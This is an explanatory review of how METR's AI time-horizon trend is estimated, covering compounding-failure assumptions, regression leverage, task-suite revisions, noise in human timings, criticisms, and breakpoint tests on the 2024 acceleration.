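We also can't infer much from the good fit about why models fail. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. But Holmes and Schmitt point out that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one idea, after which little can go wrong. If the curve fits these problems too, a good fit on software tasks is weak evidence that those tasks are chains.

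### What repeated runs add

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that even a perfectly measured success curve can't establish the later claim, that failure rates fall during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes, the other half have a half-life of three hours, and the failure rate stays constant during each task. Over the whole set, the success rate drops by 54% as length goes from zero to one hour, by 30% from one hour to two, and by 22% from two to three. The failure rate appears to fall only because the successes at greater lengths come almost entirely from the easier half.

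Repeated runs can help show whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, passing a 30-minute task twice is as likely as passing an equally demanding 60-minute task once. A falling rate would make the single 60-minute pass more likely than the two shorter ones, and a rising rate would make it less likely. Zhao made this comparison with METR's public data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the results suggested a rising rate.

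That second finding is fragile. On the enlarged suite, it disappeared for all ten frontier models when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing. It also depends on treating a one-hour task as the first hour of a longer one. Constant failure rates would produce the same data if difficulty for AI grew faster than human time. Zhao argues that separating these explanations requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

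### Making the same task longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, came close to doing this with a benchmark called HORIZON. They lengthened tasks that involved using websites, running commands on a computer, querying databases or moving blocks with simulated robot arms. Sometimes they inserted required steps, such as an extra permission check, and sometimes they joined short tasks together. One combined task was to find out what customers thought of a brush and how much the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order had cost. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted more than 700 tasks, in over 3,100 runs.

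Success generally held steady or fell slightly as tasks were first extended, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites, and later on operating-system and database tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a transition region for each model in each kind of work and reject a universal breaking point.

They give exact figures for the robot arms, at four increasing lengths:

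| | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

If each extension had only added an independent job as hard as the first, GPT-5-mini would have scored 86%, 79% and 74% at the three greater lengths. Its actual scores fell far more steeply. One likely reason is that the agent had to write its whole plan in advance and couldn't see or correct what the arms did. The samples are also small. All eight percentages are consistent with nine tasks run three times each, and GPT-5-mini's 26% has a standard deviation of 23 points.

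With a constant failure rate, success follows qⁿ, which falls fastest at the start. A level stretch followed by a collapse therefore suggests a failure rate that rises with length, in line with Zhao's result for the strongest models on the original suite. But the extensions varied in size. An extension might add two or three actions to a database task and only one or two to an operating-system task, so some of the sharpness may come from how the tasks were spaced.

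Sinha and colleagues had more control over length, but their task was very artificial. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Models did not need to plan or use outside knowledge, so they could fail only by not carrying out known steps correctly.

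The first models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without any written reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns. At a constant 99% success rate per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fail that often, so its accuracy was falling as the task went on.

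To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the length well but still made more mistakes when the record contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

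Reasoning models did not have this weakness. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not fix the problem, so the way reasoning models are trained may matter too. But reasoning models also drop their earlier reasoning from the context and treat each turn separately. This may be part of the explanation, because deleting earlier turns also helped ordinary models.

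The gap was wider when models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of steps each model could do with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than about six. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the errors were independent, Claude would make one error in about 1,900 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800, a difference too small to show in an ordinary accuracy score.

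This result is the clearest experimental sign that reasoning training could cause a sudden jump in a trend, because the number of steps completed rose more than tenfold between two closely related models. It probably overstates the effect on METR's chart, though. Prompting ordinary models to write out their working also considerably increased the number of steps they completed in this test, and keeping a running total is the kind of task where written notes help most.

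### Where multiplying the steps goes wrong

The formula qⁿ assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. In practice an agent can often notice and fix a mistake, especially in software, where a failed test or an error message reveals it. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps make the task fail, and the halfway point moves from 69 steps to 693. The horizon grows tenfold even though the agent makes mistakes at the same rate.

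Some of the measured progress may have come about this way. In its first paper, METR attributed the rising horizons partly to better tool use and greater self-awareness during tasks, as well as to better logical reasoning. On Project Euler, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 0.56 hours when it worked alone and 1.44 hours inside a program that could break up the problem, use tools and try again. Grok 4 Fast's horizon was 0.32 hours alone and 1.73 hours inside a similar program. Holmes and Schmitt caution that these were not controlled comparisons, because the number of attempts and the design of the programs also varied.

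Steps are not independent either. One error can lead to more, as in the running-total experiment. One web agent in Wang and colleagues' study kept clicking away from the page that held the answer until it ran out of moves. Failures are also less random than the formula implies. An agent that always fails at one kind of step in a hundred and always succeeds at the rest would still pass half of all 69-step tasks on average, but it would get the same result every time it repeated a given task. METR's repeated runs mostly end the same way, so they look more like this than like random slips. Being more careful would not raise q for such an agent. It would have to learn to do more kinds of step.

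Finally, some tasks take people a long time because they need an idea that is hard to find. An agent that halves its rate of slips gains little on these. Other tasks are long but have few steps that depend on one another. If failures compounded at a constant rate, making a task ten times longer would cut a 60% success rate to 0.6%. On the written job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, the success rate fell only slightly.

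## Drawing a trend line through few points

METR gets its doubling time from a second fit, in which each frontier model counts as a single point. Kwa and colleagues used the equation

log₂(h) = α + β × (release date)

where h is the model's 50% horizon and the release date is the day its developer first announced it. Ordinary least squares finds the α and β that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. With dates in days, the doubling time is 1/β. Twelve frontier models, from GPT-2 to o3, gave 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

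The interval comes from a bootstrap. METR's software draws task families at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, then refits everything. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval shows how much the answer depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. It doesn't account for the small number of models, or for the possibility that the trend isn't a straight line.

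### Why the oldest models matter so much

The least-squares slope is

β = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is a model's release date, yᵢ is the logarithm of its horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The further a model's date lies from the average date, the more its horizon affects the slope, which statisticians call leverage. The average date for the twelve models is July 2023, and the sum in the denominator divides up as follows.

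| Models | Released | Share of Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 45% |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 4% |
| Two versions of GPT-4 | March and November 2023 | under 1% |
| Seven later models | May 2024 to April 2025 | 28% |

If o3's horizon were twice as long, the doubling time would fall by about five days, and if GPT-2's were twice as long, it would rise by about 13 days. Even large errors in the horizons of the two GPT-4 models would hardly change the slope.

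GPT-2's horizon is hard to measure precisely, but METR argues that it matters little whether the horizon is half a second or three seconds. Half a second would give a doubling time of about 186 days and three seconds about 214, both inside the confidence interval. Because the trend spans nearly twelve doublings, even a large error at one end changes the slope only slightly. For the same reason, a change in the latest models barely affects the long-run slope.

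### What a high R² can hide

Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for the straight line, meaning that it accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. Most of that variation comes from the large gap between GPT-2 and the models of 2025, so any rising line that runs from one to the other will account for most of the variation.

Suppose the horizon had doubled exactly every eight months until the start of 2024 and every four months after that. A single straight line fits this invented trend closely at the twelve real release dates, with an R² of 0.98, and gives a doubling time of 206 days. That is almost the doubling time METR published, even though the invented horizon never grew at that rate. At the last model, the line is too low by a factor of 1.7, which is within the usual error for a single horizon.

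Kwa and colleagues considered curves that bend on the log scale, but decided that with twelve points such a curve would probably fit the noise. They noticed that o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They left a formal test for a breakpoint to later work.

### Few models at either end

METR's trend line includes only three models from the four years before GPT-4, and METR added them late. Its first estimate, a doubling time of about six months, used nine models from 2023 and 2024 and tasks that take people a minute or more. The error bars were very wide because only two of the models were from 2023, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. To extend the line backwards, METR wrote 66 one-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds.

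The horizons of the three oldest models depend almost entirely on those 66 tasks. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates. GPT-2 got 40% of the tasks right, the GPT-3 substitute 65%, and the GPT-3.5 substitute 95%. On the longer software tasks, the substitutes scored 0% and 1%, and METR entered zeros for GPT-2 without running it. GPT-3.5's horizon of about 30 seconds is mainly an interpolation, because it falls in a gap between the short tasks, most of which take under 15 seconds, and the longer ones, most of which take over four minutes.

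The two groups of tasks also differ in how METR timed them. For the short tasks, METR timed its own staff only while they read a question and chose an answer. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Leaving out that overhead would shorten the horizons of the GPT-4 generation more than those of later models. Growth would then look slower before 2023 and faster afterward.

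The acceleration that METR noted in March 2025 depended on a handful of models. Even the revised paper included only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and METR had little confidence in the faster trend. Models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from open-source software projects.

The 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench is probably too short, because the task times came from annotators' estimates, which were far too low for the easy bugs. METR had contractors try four bugs labeled as taking under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Such errors make weak models' horizons too short but barely change strong models' horizons, so growth looks faster than it was. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench and over six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had 51 minutes on SWE-bench and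 39 on METR's. If the estimates had been off by the same proportion at every task length, the slope would not have changed.

### A change of task suite

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with TH1.1, which provided a natural test of how much the trend depends on the tasks. METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks, corrected 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. It also switched the software that runs the agents, and re-measured 14 of its 33 models.

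| Doubling time for models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker confirmation than it looks. METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different set-up, and used their TH1 horizons in both columns. The earliest points, which can affect the trend line's slope most, were therefore the same in both fits.

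The points in the middle and at the late end of the trend did move. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, o3's from 94 to 121, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. METR observed that the points since 2019 now fit a straight line slightly less well. Because the middle is lower and the end is higher, they look a little more like a curve that bends upwards.

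The two GPT-4 models are the earliest points in the trend from 2023, so they have high leverage, as GPT-2 does in the longer trend. Their horizons are also between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian showed that a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. Some of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from influential points that are hard to measure. But the rise in GPT-5's horizon also contributed, and that model is well outside this range.

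The new software explains only a small part of the change. On the old tasks, it lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the results were nearly the same.

The horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 according to TH1 and every 131 days according to TH1.1, which is about a quarter faster. The newer figure is just inside TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes what might happen with a completely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1. It thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Estimates from two versions of the same organisation's suite differ by 34 days, so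 a doubling time for the period since 2023 is not accurate to the nearest week.

### A growth rate from two models

A calculation with two models shows how errors in the horizons affect the growth rate. In TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes (95% interval 32 to 106), and Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729). Anthropic released them about 273 days apart, in February and November 2025. The horizon grew by a factor of 5.33, or 2.42 doublings, so the doubling time was 273/2.42 = 113 days.

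Pairing the opposite ends of the intervals gives a very wide range of doubling times. The doubling time is about 400 days if the horizon rose from 106 minutes to 170, but only 60 days if it rose from 32 minutes to 729.

That range is wider than the real uncertainty, partly because the two estimates are unlikely to be at opposite extremes. If their errors were independent, the 95% range for the doubling time would be roughly 70 to 260 days.

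The errors are not independent either, because both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose METR's tasks are easier for AI systems than other tasks of the same length, so both horizons are 50% too long. The correct horizons would be 40 minutes and 213 minutes, but their ratio would still be 5.33 and the doubling time would still be 113 days. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the range for the doubling time would narrow to about 80 to 190 days. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

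How much the errors cancel is less clear. Kwa and colleagues called them highly correlated, but in January 2026 METR wrote only that the error bars for comparing models are "a bit smaller". The errors cancel most between models of similar ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon depends mostly on tasks of up to a few hours, while Opus 4.5's depends more on longer ones. If METR has misjudged only the long tasks, the error affects Opus 4.5 much more and distorts the estimated growth rate.

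The estimated doubling time also depends on which models are compared. The horizon's doubling time was 89 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, but 158 days from o3 to Opus 4.5. A regression reduces such differences, but only slightly when it has just seven or eight points.

### The thin top of the suite

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest. The extra tasks still helped lower the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval, from 4.4 times its estimated horizon in TH1 to 2.3 times in TH1.1.

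The improvement did not carry over to the next model, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. When a bootstrap draw leaves out several of its failures, few remain to bring the fitted curve down. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it is extrapolated beyond the data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that abilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure in November 2026.

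METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. That would also change the trend. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon were exactly one hour, the doubling time between the two models would be 149 days if Opus 4.6's were 5 hours, 97 days if it were 12, and 57 days if it were 66.

Part of the fall from 14.5 hours to the later figure of 12 came from correcting a mistake. Until March 2026, METR fitted its success curves with a penalty that made them slightly too shallow. This lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, making the trend a little too steep. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. That is small compared with the six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, but not compared with the growth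 in a single year.

### Errors in the human times

Barry's analysis for METR also estimated how noisy the human times are. He compared the times different people took on the same task, and compared METR's advance estimates with the times people later took. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four.

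Random errors of this size largely cancel out over a scale on which the longest tasks are some 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But they cause a bias at the top of the scale, where many tasks rank among the longest because their recorded times are too high. This makes the strongest models seem to solve longer tasks than they really do.

Barry tried to measure the bias by adding artificial noise to the task lengths, seeing how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating back to no noise. This suggested the 50% horizons of frontier models were about 30% too high, though he couldn't rule out anything between no reduction and a 60% reduction. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised Opus 4.6's horizon by between 0 and 150%. As a simpler check, he counted every task over eight hours as eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

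Noise made little difference to the horizon estimates for models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower only the end of the trend line. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% would lengthen the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 113 days to 144.

Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised a related concern about the long tasks that have no measured human times. If METR has systematically overestimated or underestimated how long these tasks take people, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. If such errors doubled Opus 4.5's horizon, for example, the extra doubling would be only a small part of the rise since GPT-2, so the long-run trend would change little. But it would be 40% of the rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without it, the doubling time between the two Claude models would be 193 days, close to the old seven-month pace, and most of the recent acceleration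 would disappear.

METR also times only successful attempts, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. On the longer tasks people often failed more than half the time, and those who gave up might have needed longer than those who finished. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the time estimates for long tasks may be too low, in which case AI has progressed faster than the chart shows. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

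### Critics of the chart

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's data on how long people take to complete tasks are too weak to support any conclusion about AI progress. METR used 286 successful attempts for 97 software tasks, or about three per task, from people recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. Witkin also objects that many of the tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised, and that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the tasks.

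These are good reasons to distrust the height of the points, but they matter less for the slope. If METR's contractors were 50% slower than typical engineers at every length, all the horizons would be 50% too long and the doubling time would be the same. The effect of the pay is also less clear than Witkin suggests. METR asks people to finish as quickly as they can, and the fastest person on a task earned an extra bonus. Kwa and colleagues worried that the payments had encouraged contractors to guess or give up early.

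Both sides of the debate over realism can cite the same data. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or unclear feedback, and found that each additional feature lowered success by about eight percentage points. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. None of the tasks had more than eight of the 16 features, whereas writing a good research paper would have at least nine, so the result may not extend to work of that kind.

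Memorisation is harder to dismiss, because it could affect newer models more, which would make the trend line steeper. When METR left out the tasks it had published, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, though Opus 4.6 was a large exception. That check may not cover all the tasks Witkin has in mind, since some have solutions elsewhere on the internet.

The December 2025 essay that blamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's short horizon on its failures at two-to-four-hour tasks also pointed out that TH1 had only 14 tasks between about one and four hours, the range the frontier moved through during 2025. Many of these tasks concerned cybersecurity or machine learning, and METR had published descriptions of their topics. If a developer trained a model heavily on such problems, for whatever reason, the model's horizon could rise a good deal from solving one or two more tasks. METR has largely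 accepted the point about the number of tasks, and its January 2026 note called the shortage of tasks over two hours a growing problem.

The essay also argued that the logistic success curve almost guarantees an exponential trend, since each additional task solved multiplies the horizon by some factor. This is mistaken, because the trend also depends on when models come out. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 two years later with the same results, its horizon would have been the same, but its point would have been far below the trend line. A METR researcher also replied that many other curves produce the same exponential trend.

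The essay made a stronger point when it noted that success falls smoothly with task length mainly because of METR's very short tasks. When a reader removed them, the R² between task length and success rate dropped from 0.83 to 0.51, but the slope hardly changed. A narrower range of lengths lowers R² even when the underlying relationship is the same, just as the wide range of horizons since 2019 raises it.

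### The November 2026 robustness check

ErnestScribbler tested one of these weaknesses by re-estimating how long humans take on each task, which METR treats as exactly known. The reanalysis accounted for failed attempts and for tasks with only a few timings or only an estimate, and included the resulting uncertainty in the time horizons and the trend.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%.

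This is strong evidence against the idea that careless timing produced the trend. It is weaker evidence about the acceleration, because an error that affects all tasks alike cannot change the slope, and the dispute over 2025 is about errors that grow with task length. ErnestScribbler describes one such possible error but could not test for it with the available data. METR tries to match people to suitable tasks, so the hardest tasks may have gone to the strongest people, who finish sooner. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and the horizons of the newest models would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the additional data needed to check this.

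## Testing for a slope change or a step

A straight line can fit METR's horizons closely even if the growth rate changed, so a good fit doesn't show whether progress sped up. The usual test is to fit other shapes to the same points, some with a bend and some with a jump, and see which fits best. Most such tests show progress speeding up in 2024, but the estimated dates differ. A jump may also show up as a bend in a test that allows only for bends.

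### Three shapes for the trend

Let t be a model's release date in years and y its score. The score can be the logarithm of the time horizon, or a rating such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The simplest trend is a single line:

y = a + b t

Here b is the growth per year. Two joined lines have a slope that changes at a breakpoint, the date T:

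y = a + b t + c max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero before T and adds c to the slope after T. The two lines meet at T, so the curve can change slope there but cannot jump.

Another option is to give reasoning models a line of their own:

y = a₁ + b₁ t (other models)

y = a₂ + b₂ t (reasoning models)

These lines don't have to meet. If their slopes are equal, reasoning models sit a fixed distance above the others, which is a pure step. If b₂ is larger than b₁, the trend can have both a step and a slope change. The analyst doesn't have to search for the date of a break, because a model's type determines its line. For example, GPT-4.5 belongs on the first line because it had no reasoning training, even though OpenAI released it in 2025.

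Two lines joined at a breakpoint mislead when the real trend contains a step, because they can only represent the jump as extra slope. Suppose, as an invented example, that ability grows by 0.35 units a year, jumps by 0.1 in September 2024 and then grows by 0.55 a year. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one 0.1/(0.55 − 0.35) = 0.5 years before the jump, in March 2024. If few models came out in those six months, the best joined fit would have its breakpoint around March, six months before the actual change.

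### How analysts choose between shapes

Since extra adjustable numbers nearly always improve the fit, analysts often compare shapes by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity. For least-squares fits it is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted values. The shape with the lowest BIC wins. With twelve models, each extra fitted value adds about 2.5. Joined lines need two more than a single line, so they win only if they cut the squared errors by about a third.

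A break can pass the BIC test too easily, because the fitting program tries every possible break date and keeps the best. This gives it many chances to match noise, but BIC counts the date as just one fitted value. The formula is also a large-sample approximation that treats the points as independent. Frontier models are not independent, since each one counts only if it beats the last, and a model with a luckily high score can keep later ones off the list. BIC also compares only the shapes the analyst has fitted. If the trend took a step and the only candidates are one line and two joined lines, the joined lines will probably win, and the analyst will report a slope change.

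Analysts can fit each shape to the earlier points and check which best predicts the later ones. This removes the advantage a shape gets from fitting noise. With a dozen points, though, each test depends on a handful of later models, and repeated tests reuse the same ones, so one surprising release can decide the ranking. No shape can predict a break before it happens. Just after a break, the new slope has to be estimated from two or three points, so a straight line may predict better even though it is wrong.

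Korenblit refitted METR's time horizons with Bayesian methods, using two lines joined at a break. The fit put the break in early 2024, with a slope almost eight times as steep afterwards. But when Korenblit compared this model with a single line on predictive accuracy, it received only 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls a lean rather than a clear win. A large change in the fitted slope is therefore not strong evidence by itself that the trend changed.

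### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran the most thorough comparison so far, using data from 2023 onwards on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a maths index, and an index based on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI built the maths index from the results of several competition and research-level tests using item response theory. WeirdML V2 is a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

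Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric:

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant growth |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A step, a slope change or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line or two joined lines, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one bend |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Growth that speeds up very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Growth that speeds up at a constant rate |
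| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Growth that speeds up more or less sharply, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth whose speed rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that becomes infinite on the date t₀ |

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured how well it predicted later ones. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. The first window ended in June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the maths index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each window.

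It also prepared the data in four ways, in case the choice of models drove the result. One version kept only models that set a record. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one of them with straight lines between records so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

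Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Across the three, fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

The evidence for the speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for that particular shape. Epoch AI tested the best curve for each metric by dropping single data points, or a tenth of the days at a time, and checking whether a different curve then came out best. On each metric, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate. These curves' forecasts would soon diverge, because one reaches infinity on a fixed date and another continues in a straight line.

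The three metrics are also not fully independent confirmations, because they cover many of the same models, and both the ECI and the maths index use results from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. The reasoning split was also chosen with hindsight. There were no reasoning models to fit a second line to before September 2024, so the earliest tests on METR's horizons and the ECI could not include it. By April 2026, reasoning models were already known to have done well, which made the split an obvious one to test.

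Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under these conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so its early slope is poorly known and the test could easily have missed a real break. It is therefore weak evidence that progress did not accelerate on some kinds of work.

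A better reason for doubt is that the other three metrics lean heavily on programming and maths. Developers have deliberately targeted both, and reinforcement learning is easy to apply to them because a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute also arrived at about the same time as reasoning models, so the split can show how large the change was but not what caused it.

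### Why the break seems to come before o1

Several fits date the start of the speed-up months before o1-preview came out in September 2024, which is earlier than expected if reasoning models caused it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, introduced the method behind the ECI and used it to look for a break. Fitting two joined lines gave a breakpoint in April 2024, with ability growing by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Under the paper's conversion from ability to time horizon, these rates correspond to doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months.

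METR's horizons can give a similar date. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, the author repeatedly removed a random fifth of the frontier models and refitted the joined lines. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024 and a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April. The two dates for METR's horizons are therefore about six months apart, and only the October date is after o1-preview's release.

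One explanation is that the cause came before o1. Developers may already have been using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without yet training models to write long chains of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek published such a method in early 2024. Some people suspected Anthropic of using a similar one because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, was unusually good at programming for a model without reasoning training. Developers reveal little about their training, so this is hard to check.

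Claude 3.5 Sonnet does little to explain the break in the ECI, though. Ho and colleagues list estimated abilities for a selection of well-known models, with the reasoning models mostly at a high-effort setting. These are the ones that beat every earlier model on the list:

| Model | Released | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
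| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 2.29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

Ability rose by 0.21 in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.35 in the next three months, and by 0.49 in the eleven months after that. The 0.35 rise came with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 0.04 above GPT-4o. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* noted that the 2024 speed-up in the ECI was visible for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's.

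The date of the break may be imprecise. Fitted to the nine scores above, a single line leaves squared errors of 0.178, two joined lines 0.028 and two separate lines 0.012. Joined and separate lines both have four fitted values, so they receive the same BIC penalty, and the separate lines score better because their errors are smaller. The joined lines fit equally well with a break at any date from March 2023 to March 2024, because only GPT-4 lies on the early side. If the scores actually jumped in September, all of these dates are too early.

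The choice of shape also changes the forecast. After the break, the joined lines rise by 0.72 units a year, which means the time horizon doubles every 3.1 months. The separate line for reasoning models rises by 0.56 units a year, a doubling every 4.0 months. The joined lines are steeper because they can only fit the jump at o1-mini as part of the continuing growth.

Nine scores from a list of examples cannot prove a step, and Ho and colleagues fitted their trend to a fuller set of models. Still, a step at the first reasoning models would pull the breakpoint of any joined fit toward the April date. The paper gives April in the text and March in a caption. It also notes that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

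METR's horizons are even less reliable for dating the break, because the models of early and mid-2024 fall in the flat region between two and 30 minutes. The LessWrong reanalysis found a narrow range of dates when it removed models, but this is little reassurance, because removing models does not correct errors in the horizons of those that remain. Reinforcement learning before o1 may well have helped on software tasks, but the early break date is not good evidence that it did, since a step in September could produce the same date.

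### How soon a speed-up becomes visible

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method would detect a new acceleration. They simulated histories in which models' ability suddenly began growing two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. They generated benchmark scores from these histories, estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone, and fitted joined lines to the estimates for the best models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a large enough factor.

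With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

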